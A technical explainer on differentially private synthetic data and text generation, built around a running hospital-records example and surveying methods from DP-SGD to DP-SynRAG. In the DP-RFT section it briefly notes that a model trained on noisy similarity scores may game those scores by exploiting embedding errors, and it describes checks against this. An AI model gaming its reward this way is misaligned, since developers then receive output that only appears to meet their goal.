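Suppose the hospital files each of its 10,000 patients under one of 100 main diagnoses and publishes the number of patients under each. As with the first names in the census, each patient affects only one count, so Laplace noise of scale 1 on every count gives ε = 1 for the whole table. By Dwork and Roth's bound, there is at least a 95% chance that no count is off by more than ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6.

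The counts would be far less accurate if the hospital treated them as 100 separate releases, because each would get ε = 0.01 and need noise of scale 100. Wu sets this comparison as an exercise. The noise required also depends on how much one patient can change the counts. If neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one patient for another, two counts can change, so the noise scale has to double. If a patient can appear under up to five diagnoses, the noise needs a scale of 5, and the 95% bound rises to about 38.

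Suppose a hospital has 812 patients with diabetes and one with a rare disease, and adding noise changes these counts to 813.7 and −0.6. The hospital rounds the first to 814 and replaces the second with 0. Both corrections use only the noisy counts, so they cause no further privacy loss. The hospital could also write 814 one-line records saying "diabetes" and do the same for the other diseases, producing a crude set of synthetic records, again with no further privacy loss.

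If someone asks the synthetic records a million times how many patients have diabetes, the answer is 814 every time, and so is the average. The averaging attack on the original notes needed new noise in each answer. Here the hospital drew the noise only once, so repeating the question cannot separate it from the true count.

With fresh noise at ε = 1 per answer, the average of a million answers would have an error of about 0.0014, and composition would charge accordingly. Simple addition gives a total ε of 1,000,000. The tighter accounting of *Concentrated Differential Privacy* gives about 505,000 at δ = 10^−6, which is just as meaningless as protection. The hospital could hold the total at 1 by adding more noise to each answer, but the answers would be useless:

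| Way of answering a million questions | Standard deviation of the noise in one count | Total ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the table once and reuse it | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fresh Laplace noise for every answer | 1.4 | about 505,000 |
| Fresh Gaussian noise, with the total held at 1 | about 5,400 | 1 |

The table has drawbacks. It can't show how many of the diabetics are over seventy, because the hospital didn't publish that breakdown. Errors also build up when a question combines many entries. If someone adds up all 100 counts to get the number of patients, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 14, compared with 1.4 if the hospital had counted the patients directly. Everyone who asks about the rare disease gets 0 for as long as the table is in use.

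Richer synthetic records can answer more kinds of question, but not all of them accurately. If a collection gave nearly exact counts for every possible group of patients, an attacker could use them to rebuild the original records, as in Dinur and Nissim's attack. That would contradict the privacy guarantee. So a private collection must answer some questions poorly, and its creators have to choose which ones it should answer well.

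If the table is too rough, the hospital has to go back to the notes for a better one, which normally adds to the total privacy loss. With some planning, it can avoid adding the two tables' losses together. Suppose it wants to publish a rough table now, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, and perhaps a better one later, with a standard deviation of 5. It makes the better table first and keeps it secret. Then it adds further noise with a variance of 75 to that table and publishes the result. The variances add up to 25 + 75 = 100, so the rough table has the intended standard deviation of 10.

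If the hospital later publishes the better table too, the two tables together reveal no more than the better one alone, because anyone could have made the rough table from it. Under concentrated differential privacy, the two tables have a combined ρ of 0.02, compared with 0.025 if their noise were independent. Räisä and colleagues use the same principle to raise ε step by step. If the hospital compares the rough table with the real notes to decide whether it needs the better one, that comparison also uses privacy budget.

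### How much less can the records reveal?

The theorem gives an upper bound on privacy loss. A program that ignores the table and always prints "Good morning" reveals nothing about the patients, but the theorem's bound for it is still ε = 1. A program that prints the whole table reveals everything the table does. Synthetic records fall between these extremes if the hospital withholds part of the system that produced them.

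Many private generators are trained with differential privacy and then turn random numbers, called seeds, into records. The ε of the training covers the release of the generator and, by post-processing, the release of its records. A hospital that publishes only the records and hides the generator and the seeds may therefore leak less than its ε suggests. Researchers call this *privacy amplification*. In earlier experiments, attacks on synthetic data had sometimes extracted less than the guarantee allowed, but nobody had proved that hiding the generator was the reason.

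In a 2025 paper, Pierquin and colleagues studied a simple generator, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. The seed is a list of d numbers, and each of the k values in a synthetic record is a sum of them weighted by one column of the grid. If attackers can choose the seed, they can set every entry but one to zero and read off one row of the grid. If Mrs Hall's record affects only that row, a single synthetic record reveals as much about her as the whole generator would. Users who can write their own prompts are closer to this situation than readers of a finished collection.

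The paper also had a positive result for seeds that are random and hidden, but it covered only small releases. Ignoring constants, the advantage disappears once the hospital publishes about d/k² records, which is ten records for a generator with d = 1,000 rows and k = 10 values per record. This seemed natural, since an attacker with enough records should be able to work out the generator.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, show that part of a linear generator can stay hidden even when an attacker has unlimited synthetic records. In their setting, the true parameters depend on the private data, the hospital adds Gaussian noise to them once, and each record comes from a fresh Gaussian seed. In the simplest case, k = 1, each record is a single number and the generator is a list of d numbers, which can be pictured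 as an arrow in d dimensions. Every synthetic record is then a draw from a bell curve around zero whose width is the arrow's length. With unlimited records, an attacker can learn the arrow's length exactly but not its direction. If Mrs Hall's record changed only the direction, the synthetic records would show no trace of her.

For larger k, an unlimited number of records reveals only the lengths of the grid's columns and the angles between them. This limits how much any number of records can leak.

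How far below the generator's own leak that ceiling lies depends on the size of the parameters. Measure lengths in units of the noise, and let R be the largest length the true parameters have on the two neighbouring datasets. When one person's influence is small, the Rényi divergence for unlimited records is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

times the divergence for releasing the generator. The formula gives these factors:

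| Size of the parameters (R) | 10 rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The length of the arrow explains the pattern. Suppose there are 100 rows and Mrs Hall's record lengthens the true arrow from 1 to 1.1. In the generator, this is a shift of 0.1 against noise of 1. An attacker who has only the records sees the squared length of the noisy arrow, which averages about 101 and varies by about 14 from the noise alone. Her record raises that average by 0.21, so its effect is almost invisible. If her record instead lengthens the true arrow from 100 to 100.1, the squared length rises by about 20 and varies by about 200, so the shift is a tenth of the noise, as in the generator. With large parameters, an attacker can therefore learn nearly as much about her record from the length as from the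 generator.

Pierquin and colleagues prove that if the generator's parameters can be arbitrarily large, releasing unlimited synthetic records has no better privacy guarantee than releasing the generator itself. To claim a smaller privacy loss, the hospital must know in advance that the parameters stay below some limit for every possible dataset. It can enforce a limit by scaling down parameters that grow too large, and some forms of regression have one built in. Pierquin and colleagues also give a bound that holds when one person's influence is not small, but they don't expect it to be tight.

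To see whether the effect extends beyond linear generators, they attacked small variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to turn random numbers into new records. They trained each one on one of two four-record datasets that differed in a single record, adding noise at every training step. Each record had three yes-or-no values, so only eight different records were possible. The attack trained 3,000 generators for practice and learned from them, then tried to tell which of the two original datasets a synthetic dataset came from.

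Its success levelled off quickly as the synthetic dataset grew from 10 records towards 1,000, and the level was lower for networks that took longer seeds (from 4 to 128 numbers). Both trends match the theory for linear generators, even though the theory requires a limit on the size of the parameters and the experimenters set none.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the attack results are measurements without proof. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model that writes patient notes. A hospital loses nothing by keeping its generator and seeds secret, but it still has to report the full ε of the training.

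## How can a language model write records under differential privacy?

For the post-processing theorem to cover a collection of synthetic notes, the hospital has to add noise at some point between reading the real notes and finishing the text. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the main methods as versions of one procedure. The designer starts with a way of producing text that works without privacy, finds the step that repeatedly takes information from the real records, and makes that step private. That step is the change to the model's weights in training, the choice of the next token in prompting, and the selection when a program keeps the best of many drafts. The total privacy loss then grows with the number of training steps, tokens written or rounds of selection.

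### Noise in the training

Fine-tuning means further training a language model on a smaller set of texts. The model predicts each token of a note from the tokens before it. The training program uses the errors to calculate how to adjust each weight so that the model would predict this note better. That list of adjustments is the note's *gradient*. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of notes, moves the weights a little in that direction, then repeats this with the next batch. If only Mrs Hall's note describes a certain rare disease, its gradient may be large and unlike the others, and after enough steps the model may be able to reproduce the note.

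*DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) changes each training step by computing a separate gradient for every note, shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, and adding Gaussian noise to every number in the sum of the gradients. Mrs Hall's note can change the sum by at most C, however unusual it is, so each step is an ordinary use of the Gaussian mechanism. The privacy losses from all the steps add up by composition.

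Each step loses less privacy than it would from its noise alone, because it uses a random batch of notes and the batch is kept secret. Suppose a step would have ε = 1 if it used all the notes. If it uses a random 1% of them instead, its ε falls to ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Under advanced composition with δ′ = 10^−6, a thousand such steps have a total ε of about 3.1, ignoring the small δ of each step.

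The privacy guarantee covers the trained weights, so the hospital can generate any number of notes from them without weakening it. To control the subject matter, developers put a short label, such as the ward and main diagnosis, in front of each note during training. They then prompt the trained model with a label, and it writes a note to follow. If the hospital wants the synthetic notes to match the real mix of diagnoses, it also has to use some of its privacy budget on noisy counts of the labels.

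Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this method when there are more than about 10,000 records and advise against it below 5,000, because the noise is then large compared with what so few records can contribute. It also takes the most work. The hospital needs a model whose weights it can change, and computing a gradient for each record makes training slower and uses more memory. Many developers therefore train only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. In the experiments that Ponomareva and colleagues survey, LoRA gave better synthetic text under differential privacy than training all the weights.

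The shortening step protects whatever the training program treats as one example. Programs often cut long documents into pieces to fit the model. If a program cuts Mrs Hall's discharge summary into four pieces and shortens each piece's gradient separately, the stated ε applies to each piece, and the summary as a whole gets weaker protection. This can happen even when the hospital believes it has chosen the note, or the patient, as its privacy unit.

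### Noise from the choice of words

*Private prediction* makes the choice of each token private and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Grislain's question-answering system works this way. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) used this method to write thousands of synthetic records, where earlier work had produced fewer than ten.

Each prompt contains one real record and asks the model for a similar text. The program divides the prompts into batches of, say, 250. For each batch, it clips and averages the model's scores and uses the result to write a separate set of synthetic records.

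The program never adds noise to the scores, because the draw is already random. A language model normally gives token x a probability proportional to exp(z_x / τ), where z_x is the token's score and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. This is the exponential mechanism's formula, exp(ε × score / (2 × sensitivity)), with different names for its parts. Clipping keeps every score between −c and c. In a batch of s prompts, adding or removing Mrs Hall's prompt therefore moves any token's average score by at most c/s, which is the sensitivity. Setting the two exponents equal gives the privacy loss for one token:

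ε = 2c / (sτ)

The factor of 2 arises because her prompt affects both the numerator and the denominator of a token's probability. It changes the numerator, exp(z_x / τ), by a factor of at most e^(c/(sτ)), and the denominator, the sum of these terms over all tokens, by at most the same factor. Amin and colleagues got good text with c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2, which gives an ε of 0.04 per token.

An earlier method added Gaussian noise to the probability of every token and then chose the token with the highest result. This protects the entire list of probabilities, although only the chosen token appears in the text. Amin and colleagues calculate that a comparable guarantee would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2, on probabilities that lie between 0 and 1. With that much noise, even a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have less than a 1%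 chance of writing 30 tokens without a mistake.

Clipping also limits sampling, because it raises the scores of nonsense tokens. Gemma, the model in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so small increases in the probability of each nonsense token add up. At a temperature of 2.25, the text became incoherent. Amin and colleagues fixed this by sampling only from the 1,024 tokens that the model scored highest when given no private records.

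Under concentrated differential privacy, the exponential mechanism has a ρ of at most ε²/8 per token, a quarter of the general bound, which comes to 0.0002 here. A total of ε = 1 at δ = 10^−6 for the whole text allows a ρ of about 0.0175, so the hospital can generate 87 tokens, or roughly 65 words.

Each batch has its own 87 tokens. Each real note goes into only one batch, so removing Mrs Hall's note affects only the text written from her batch, and the guarantee for one batch holds for the whole collection. This is called *parallel composition*. The hospital's 10,000 notes would make 40 batches and yield 40 synthetic notes of about 65 words each. At ε = 10, the same arithmetic gives about 6,800 tokens per batch, or about 1,350 notes of 200 tokens across all batches. Ponomareva and colleagues give a more cautious rule of thumb for ε = 10 of about 25 synthetic records of that length per 1,000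 real ones, or 250 for the hospital.

Larger batches produce more text in total. Doubling the batch size to 500 notes cuts the ρ used by each token to a quarter, so each batch can produce four times as much text. There are half as many batches, so the total doubles. This takes more computing time because the model must make 500 predictions for every token.

Parallel composition requires each note's batch to depend only on that note, for instance on a code computed from its text. If the program instead shuffles the notes and cuts them into equal batches, removing Mrs Hall's note can move other notes into different batches. Amin and colleagues assume the first method in their proof but used the second in their experiments.

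The program can also use less of the privacy budget on predictable tokens. Like Koga and colleagues' assistant, it compares the private predictions with one made from a public prompt, and it draws from the public prediction when the two are close. This helps most with text in a fixed format. Amin and colleagues generated database entries about films, all with the same named fields. At ε = 1, this method raised the number of entries from 94 to 893 and the share with valid formatting from 81% to 96%. A hospital's admission forms would probably benefit more than its free-text notes.

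*InvisibleInk* (2025) clips only the difference between each private score and the public score for the same token. On MIMIC, a research collection of real hospital records, more than 95% of these differences were no larger than about 1, because the next word depends mostly on ordinary English and medical usage. By the formula above, lowering c from 10 to 1 gives the same privacy loss per token with a tenth as many notes in each batch.

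With private prediction, the hospital gets a finished collection of synthetic notes but no private generator. If a researcher wants 500 more notes about diabetes, the program has to read the real diabetes notes again, and every token it draws from them adds to the total privacy loss.

Private prediction can still be a good choice for a small hospital. Fine-tuning has to protect the records in everything the model might ever write, whereas private prediction uses privacy budget only for the text the model does write. Amin and colleagues tested both on 1,024 news articles at ε = 1, using the synthetic articles as examples in another model's prompt. With 16 examples, that model sorted real articles into topics with 80% accuracy when the examples came from private prediction and 68% when they came from a fine-tuned generator. Fine-tuning did better with large datasets.

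### Votes for invented notes

In *private evolution*, the language model generates candidate notes without access to any real records. The real notes only help to choose among the candidates. Zinan Lin and colleagues introduced the method for images. Xie, Lin and colleagues adapted it to text as Aug-PE in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*.

The hospital first asks the language model for a varied pool of notes, using only public knowledge in the prompts ("a cardiology discharge summary for an elderly patient"). Inside the hospital, an embedding model then turns each invented and real note into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Each real note counts as one vote for the invented note closest to it. The program adds Gaussian noise to every vote count, keeps the invented notes with the highest noisy counts, and has the language model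 write several variants of each. It then repeats the voting on the enlarged pool.

Mrs Hall's note has one vote per round, so adding or removing it changes one count by 1. The rest of the process depends on the real notes only through the noisy counts, so the length of the candidates doesn't affect the privacy loss. The loss grows with the number of rounds. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6 for the whole process, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 5 votes if there is one round, and about 17 votes in each round if there are ten.

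If the hospital has 10,000 notes and 1,000 candidates, each candidate gets ten votes on average, so noise of 17 votes hides all but the very popular ones. With 100 candidates the average is 100 votes, and the ranking is much more reliable. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore suggest private evolution for cases where the synthetic records don't outnumber the real ones. They also describe a fix, grouping similar candidates and counting the votes for each group.

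The hospital can use any model that returns text, including one available only over the internet, because no real note leaves the hospital. It can also use each new note for one vote and then delete the note. If some patients have several notes, the program can scale down the votes from those notes so that a patient with twelve has no more influence than a patient with one.

But the votes based on the real notes can only select among candidates the model writes. If a ward uses abbreviations that appear nowhere in the model's training data, no candidate will contain them. Whoever writes the prompts also needs a good idea of what the private notes look like, without reading them. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend private evolution for collections of under 1,000 records and for ε below 1, where they expect other methods to fail. With so few votes and so much noise, most of the quality of the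 synthetic notes probably comes from the model's general knowledge and the prompts, and the real notes add a small correction.

Voting can also improve text generated by another method. The hospital might use ε = 9 to fine-tune a generator and ε = 1 for a vote that selects the generated notes most like the real ones. The vote uses the real notes, so the hospital has to include its ε in the total privacy budget.

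### A single push towards the real notes

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, with one list per token at each layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to these lists while the model writes can change the tone or subject of its output. *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to make a model's output resemble a private collection.

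Their program has the model write its own versions of the private texts, for instance film reviews. It runs each private text through the model and averages the activations over all the tokens to get one vector per layer. It does the same for the model's versions, and pairs each private text with one of them. For every pair, it subtracts the model version's vector from the private text's and shortens the difference to a length of at most C. The average of these differences points from the model's own texts towards the private ones. The program adds Gaussian noise to the average and rescales it to a standard length. It then adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations every time the model writes a token.

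With 500 private texts and C = 5.5, replacing one text moves the average by at most 2 × 5.5 / 500 = 0.022, so the method needs fairly little noise. It uses its privacy budget on one vector for each steered layer (four in the experiments) and on a small vote, like a single round of private evolution, that picks two model-written texts as examples for every prompt. The model can then write as many texts as the hospital likes, of any length.

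The paper's privacy theorem is flawed because it is stated for every ε but relies on the standard Gaussian formula for the noise, which holds only for ε below 1. The experiments used ε = 3 and ε = 5, but their noise came from an accounting program that doesn't depend on that formula.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the method on film reviews at ε = 3, using MAUVE, a score that measures how closely two collections of texts resemble each other. The two example texts alone gave 28.6, and adding the steering vectors raised this to 67.8. Real reviews scored 89.3 against other real reviews. However, a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones was no more accurate with the vectors (84.7%) than without them (86.3%). A few averaged vectors can make notes sound like the hospital's own, but it is harder to see how they could convey a particular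 finding, such as which drug causes confusion in patients over seventy.

### Training on noisy scores

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model without showing it the real records, which private evolution also keeps from the model. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, each text receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely.

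In their system, a program inside the private environment scores each text the model writes. It measures the text's similarity to each private document, caps each similarity at a limit c, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise. In private evolution, each document only counts toward its nearest candidate. Here it also contributes how near each candidate is, which gives the model more information. One document can change the score of every text in a batch of s by up to c, which moves the vector of scores by a Euclidean distance of up to c√s, so the noise has to grow with the square root of the batch size.

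The training program receives the noisy scores and the model's own writing, but never a private document. The model's weights are therefore post-processing of the noisy scores, so the hospital can generate any number of notes from the model without further privacy loss. The privacy loss grows with the number of batches scored using the private documents.

A model trained on scores may learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Embedding models sometimes rate very different texts as similar, especially long ones, and a model could exploit such errors. Xu and colleagues therefore give a text no reward if it strays too far from its prompt, as judged by a second language model and, for some datasets, a check on its length. These checks use no private data, so they add nothing to the privacy loss. The score averages similarity over all the private documents, which favours typical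 notes over rare ones, so the prompts have to supply variety by asking for different topics and lengths.

Xu and colleagues tried the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on medical abstracts, news articles, meeting transcripts and chat logs. The transcripts and chat logs averaged about 2,800 tokens, far longer than most private synthetic text. The method beat Aug-PE and narrowed the gap to private fine-tuning. Its gains were largest at small privacy budgets and on texts unlike the model's original training data.

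### A file of counts that any model can use

If the hospital's records are tables rather than notes, it may not need a language model until after the privacy step. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) proposes a richer version of the table of noisy diagnosis counts. A fixed rule sorts the records into groups that don't overlap, such as age bands within each ward. For each group, the hospital publishes its size, the number of patients with a certain outcome, and the distribution of every column separately for patients with and without that outcome. It also publishes outcome rates for finer subgroups. The hospital adds Laplace noise to all the counts, and the resulting file is the whole private release.

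Nnona's example is a standard table of 26,048 American adults, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. One of its twelve groups is graduates who work forty hours a week. The query for the group's size got only ε = 0.04 of the total budget of ε = 2, so its noise had a scale of 25, and the released size was 762. Another fifteen queries on the group each had noise of scale 9.6. As in the table of diagnoses, a whole distribution, such as the ages of the high earners, used no more of the budget than a single count.

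Anyone can generate rows from the file. A statistical program can find the most evenly spread distribution that fits the published counts and draw rows from it. A language model can also write the rows, from a prompt that lists how many rows should have each value. Another program then selects the rows that together match the counts best. If a better model comes out, the hospital can use it on the same file without using the records again.

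The language model was the less important part. Nnona trained classifiers on 1,000 synthetic rows and measured how often they ranked a random high earner above a random low earner. Classifiers of one type scored 0.874 when trained on rows from the statistical program, 0.859 on rows from a language model, and 0.883 on real rows. Classifiers trained on 300 rows from a language model that was given only the column names and no counts still scored 0.831, probably because the model's training data included a good deal about American incomes and this much-used table. The share of high earners in each group was badly wrong in those rows, but the same model made that mistake far less when it had the file.

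The file contains only the patterns that the hospital decided to count. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, built tables in which a row's label depends on whether it has an odd or even number of positive values, so the label can't be predicted from only some of the columns. The leading count-based methods soon failed as the number of columns grew. A version of private evolution did better because each real row votes for the synthetic row that is closest overall. It used no language model and made its variants by randomly changing values. CoRTeC is also harder to use with free-text notes, because the hospital would first have to extract the columns from them.

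### Why rewriting notes one by one is not covered

The methods above, including fine-tuning and private prediction, all combine information from many records before or while adding noise. A hospital may instead prefer to produce one synthetic note from each real one, because this keeps more detail. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) take this one-to-one approach and apply some differential privacy partway through.

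One program picks real texts as "seeds" and masks names and numbers that fit known patterns. A summarising model then writes several summaries of each seed, and the program keeps five. It scores each of these by its similarity to the seed, adds Gaussian noise to the scores, and selects the summary with the highest noisy score. A public language model writes new versions of that summary, and filters remove any that are too close to the seeds.

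Ma and Rajtmajer give a privacy proof for the selection, but the five summaries come from the real text without noise. If Mrs Hall's note is a seed, all five are likely to mention her rare disease. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 on scores between 0 and 1, so the choice is almost random, but any of the five would probably reveal her disease. The whole procedure therefore fails the definition of differential privacy, for the same reason as plain rewriting. The filter also reads the private data without noise when it compares the finished texts with the seeds. In Ma and Rajtmajer's tests, membership-inference attacks did little better than guessing, which is encouraging but doesn't limit what a stronger attack could learn.

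Rewriting each note separately can satisfy differential privacy if each rewrite is random enough. For any two notes, the probability of producing a given rewrite from one must be at most e^ε times the probability of producing it from the other. Researchers call this *local differential privacy*. The requirement is severe because, when ε is small, a note about Mrs Hall's rare disease must be nearly as likely to be rewritten as a note about a broken leg as a note that was about a broken leg to begin with.

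Suppose a rewrite keeps only the main diagnosis, which is one of 100 possibilities. The most accurate simple scheme at ε = 1 keeps the true diagnosis 2.7% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. Even if the rewrite records only whether the patient has diabetes, it has to be wrong 27% of the time. The hospital can correct for the known error rate when it estimates how many of its 10,000 patients have diabetes, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 96 patients. Adding Laplace noise to the true count gives a standard deviation of 1.4 for the same ε.

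A noisy count is much better because it adds noise once, to a total, whereas local privacy adds noise to every patient's data. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) left one-to-one rewriting out of *SynBench*, their comparison of private text generators, arguing that such rewriting either breaks the guarantee or needs local privacy, which is stricter than necessary when a trusted organisation already holds all the records.

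### Choosing a method

The hospital's access to a model may limit its choice of method before privacy does. A company that sells access to its model over the internet usually returns only text, which rules out private fine-tuning, private prediction and steering vectors. In the table, "extra text" means further synthetic records made after the hospital has used up its privacy budget.

| Method | Access to the model | Privacy loss grows with | Is extra text free? |
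| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private fine-tuning (DP-SGD) | Weights, for training | Training steps | Yes |
| Private prediction | Scores for possible next tokens | Tokens drawn from private prompts | No |
| Private evolution (Aug-PE) | Text output | Rounds of voting | Yes, but the real records have not voted on it |
| EPSVec | Internal numbers at each steered layer | Number of steered layers, plus one vote on the example texts | Yes |
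| DP-RFT | Weights, for training | Batches of text that the private records score | Yes |
| CoRTeC (tables only) | Text output, or no language model | Queries behind the published counts | Yes |
| Private seeds | Text output | No overall bound, because the noise covers only the choice of summary | No guarantee to extend |

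## How good are answers drawn from synthetic records?

A synthetic note can read like a hospital's own and still be useless to a doctor, because the noise added for privacy can remove the facts the doctor needs. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 8,000 records from Grislain's collection of artificial patients with 100 made-up diseases. A question describes a new patient's symptoms, such as itching around the waist, red ears and skin that reacts to cotton, and asks for the disease, in this case Flumplenoxis. Because the diseases are invented, a correct answer has to come from the records.

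At ε = 10, two of the methods in the previous section scored 0% on this test. An answering model got none of 1,000 questions right when it searched records from private evolution, and none when it searched records from Amin and colleagues' version of private prediction. Private evolution uses the real notes only to choose among notes the model has invented, and no model would invent a disease name like Flumplenoxis. Private prediction puts real notes in the prompts but mixes them at random. A batch of 100 notes holds about one note per disease, so when the text reaches the diagnosis, the 100 predictions are for different names and none gets enough support to be chosen. Mori and colleagues' own system, DP-SynRAG, sorts the notes by topic before writing.

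### Sorting before writing

DP-SynRAG starts by counting keywords. A language model picks the ten words that best represent what is specific to each note. For every word in a public English dictionary, the program counts the notes it was picked for and adds Gaussian noise to the count. The dictionary has to be public because a word list taken from the notes would disclose what is in them. The 500 words with the highest noisy counts become topics.

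The program then groups the notes by topic word, placing each note in the groups for words it contains, up to a limit of five groups. It works from the least common topic word to the most common, so it assigns a note to specific words such as "waistline" before vague ones. This step uses no privacy budget, since a note's groups depend only on the note itself and on words that the program has already chosen privately.

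Some notes in a group will still be off topic. The program turns every note into an embedding, adds up the embeddings in the group, adds noise to the sum, and keeps the notes most similar to the result. It aims for about 80 notes per group and sets the similarity threshold with the exponential mechanism, as Grislain's assistant does.

The program then writes the text using private prediction. It prompts the model to rephrase each note in a group without altering the important information, and combines the clipped predictions into one text of 70 tokens. If most of the 80 notes are about Flumplenoxis, their predictions agree on the name of the disease but not on the name of the patient, so the combined text tends to include only the disease's name.

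Small groups produce near-gibberish, because a few clipped predictions can't outweigh the randomness of the draw. The program therefore asks a language model whether each finished text contains a specific diagnosis, and discards those that don't. One text that Mori and colleagues count as good describes a "Patient K" with sudden limb weakness and a tingling left nostril, and gives the diagnosis as Flibberflamia Frigibulitis. A bad one starts as a case file and breaks down into fragments. The filter uses only finished texts, so it is post-processing. The remaining texts, 500 at most, replace the 8,000 notes in the assistant's search.

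### Where the privacy budget goes

Mori and colleagues add up the privacy loss under zCDP, the accounting method that keeps a running total ρ. Their total is

ρ = K/(2σ_h²) + L × [ε_θ²/8 + 1/(2σ_μ²) + (T/2) × (c/τ)²]

The term before the bracket is the loss from the keyword counts. One note changes K = 10 counts by 1 each, which is a straight-line distance of √10. The noise on each count has standard deviation σ_h. The bracket is the loss from a single group. Choosing the similarity threshold with privacy parameter ε_θ adds ε_θ²/8. The noisy sum of embeddings adds 1/(2σ_μ²), because each embedding has length 1. Each of the T = 70 tokens adds (c/τ)²/2, where c is the clipping limit and τ is the temperature.

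L is the number of groups a note may join, which is five here, so the formula multiplies the bracket by five. The total number of groups doesn't appear in the formula, because Mrs Hall's note can influence at most five texts whether the program writes 500 or 5,000. This extends parallel composition, in which each note goes into one batch, to groups that overlap.

To find the ρ that a given ε and δ allow, solve the conversion formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) for ρ:

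ρ = (√(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √(ln(1/δ)))²

With ε = 10 and δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.91, and

ρ = (√16.91 − √6.91)² = (4.11 − 2.63)² ≈ 2.2

The keyword counts use 0.1 of this privacy budget, so the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7. Generating the text uses nearly all the rest, about 0.4 per group or 0.006 per token. At a temperature of 1, the clipping limit therefore has to be lowered to about 0.11. The published settings are slightly inconsistent. Mori and colleagues list a ρ of 0.009 for the retrieval step in each group, but by their formula the threshold choice alone uses 0.02 at ε_θ = 0.4. If the program ran with those settings, the true ε would be about 10.3.

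The δ of 0.001 is loose, at eight times 1/n, where n is the number of records. This matters little here because the same ρ of 2.2 gives ε ≈ 11.5 at the much stricter δ of 0.00005.

### Three tests

Mori and colleagues ran the medical test and two others with three small language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each range in the table goes from the worst of the three models to the best. "Query-time privacy" refers to Grislain's assistant, which reads the real records for every question.

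| Test | No records | DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total | Query-time privacy, ε = 10 per answer | Real records, no privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up diseases, 1,000 questions | 0% | 61–67% | 49–67% | 85–87% |
| Film recommendations, 500 questions | 23–44% | 41–54% | 35–57% | 55–71% |
| Quiz questions, 102 questions | 66–88% | 85–91% | 83–85% | 92–95% |

On the medical questions, DP-SynRAG did as well as Grislain's assistant with one model and better with the other two, although the assistant's total ε over 1,000 answers was about 10,000. DP-SynRAG still gave the wrong disease about a third of the time.

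The film test used profiles listing the favourite films of 4,083 people, and an answer counted as right if it named any of the user's favourites. DP-SynRAG improved on the model without records by 7 to 20 percentage points, but the real records gave 14 to 25 points more. The quiz test, which used questions from the television show *Jeopardy!*, is less informative about private data. The largest model already answered 88% correctly with no records, and DP-SynRAG raised that to 91%. With query-time privacy, the score was 85%.

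The main advantage of synthetic records appears when the total privacy budget is fixed and the number of questions grows. With one question, DP-SynRAG, which answers from synthetic records, was about as accurate as Grislain's assistant. Grislain's assistant splits the budget among its answers, and at a total ε of 20 it failed completely by 20 questions. DP-SynRAG's accuracy stayed the same however many questions people asked.

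These comparisons favour DP-SynRAG, though. Koga and colleagues' assistant, which spends privacy budget only on the words that need the notes, scored 25 to 49% on the medical questions but beat DP-SynRAG on the quiz with two of the three models. Mori and colleagues didn't compare DP-SynRAG with the system by Wu and colleagues, which would have been a harder test and also caps the total privacy loss over many questions by giving each document its own budget.

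Switching off parts of DP-SynRAG showed which ones mattered. Allowing each note into only one group did by far the most damage, cutting medical accuracy by 16 to 32 points. The note then joins the group for its least common topic word, which may have little to do with the disease. Accuracy fell even though this setting (L = 1) lets the program give each group about five times as much of the privacy budget. Dropping the embedding step reduced medical accuracy by 1 to 6 points. Dropping the final filter reduced it by 9 points with one model and by less than 1 with the others. The number of topics mattered up to a point. With 100 topics instead of 500, accuracy with one model fell from 67% to 53%.

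### Patients' names in the answers

The medical records contain patients' full names, so Mori and colleagues could count how often a real name appeared in an answer. When the assistant searched the real records, it named patients in 4, 12 or 22 of the 1,000 ordinary answers, depending on the model, although none of the questions asked for a name. When the researchers asked it 100 direct questions of the form "who has this disease?", it revealed between 81 and 90 names.

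With DP-SynRAG, the averages over five runs were 0 to 2.4 names in ordinary answers and 0.25 to 1.25 in answers to direct questions. Grislain's assistant gave 1.8 to 6 names in ordinary answers and at most 2 in answers to direct questions. The few names that remain aren't necessarily leaks, because the synthetic texts contain invented names, some of which may match a real patient's by chance. Counting names can't distinguish these chance matches from leaks, and 100 simple questions are a weak test of what a determined attacker could extract.

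### Why rare diseases disappear

The average accuracy hides a steep slope. Mori and colleagues sorted the medical questions by how many records named the correct disease, and measured accuracy for each range with one of the three models:

| Records that name the disease | Query-time privacy, ε = 10 per answer | DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
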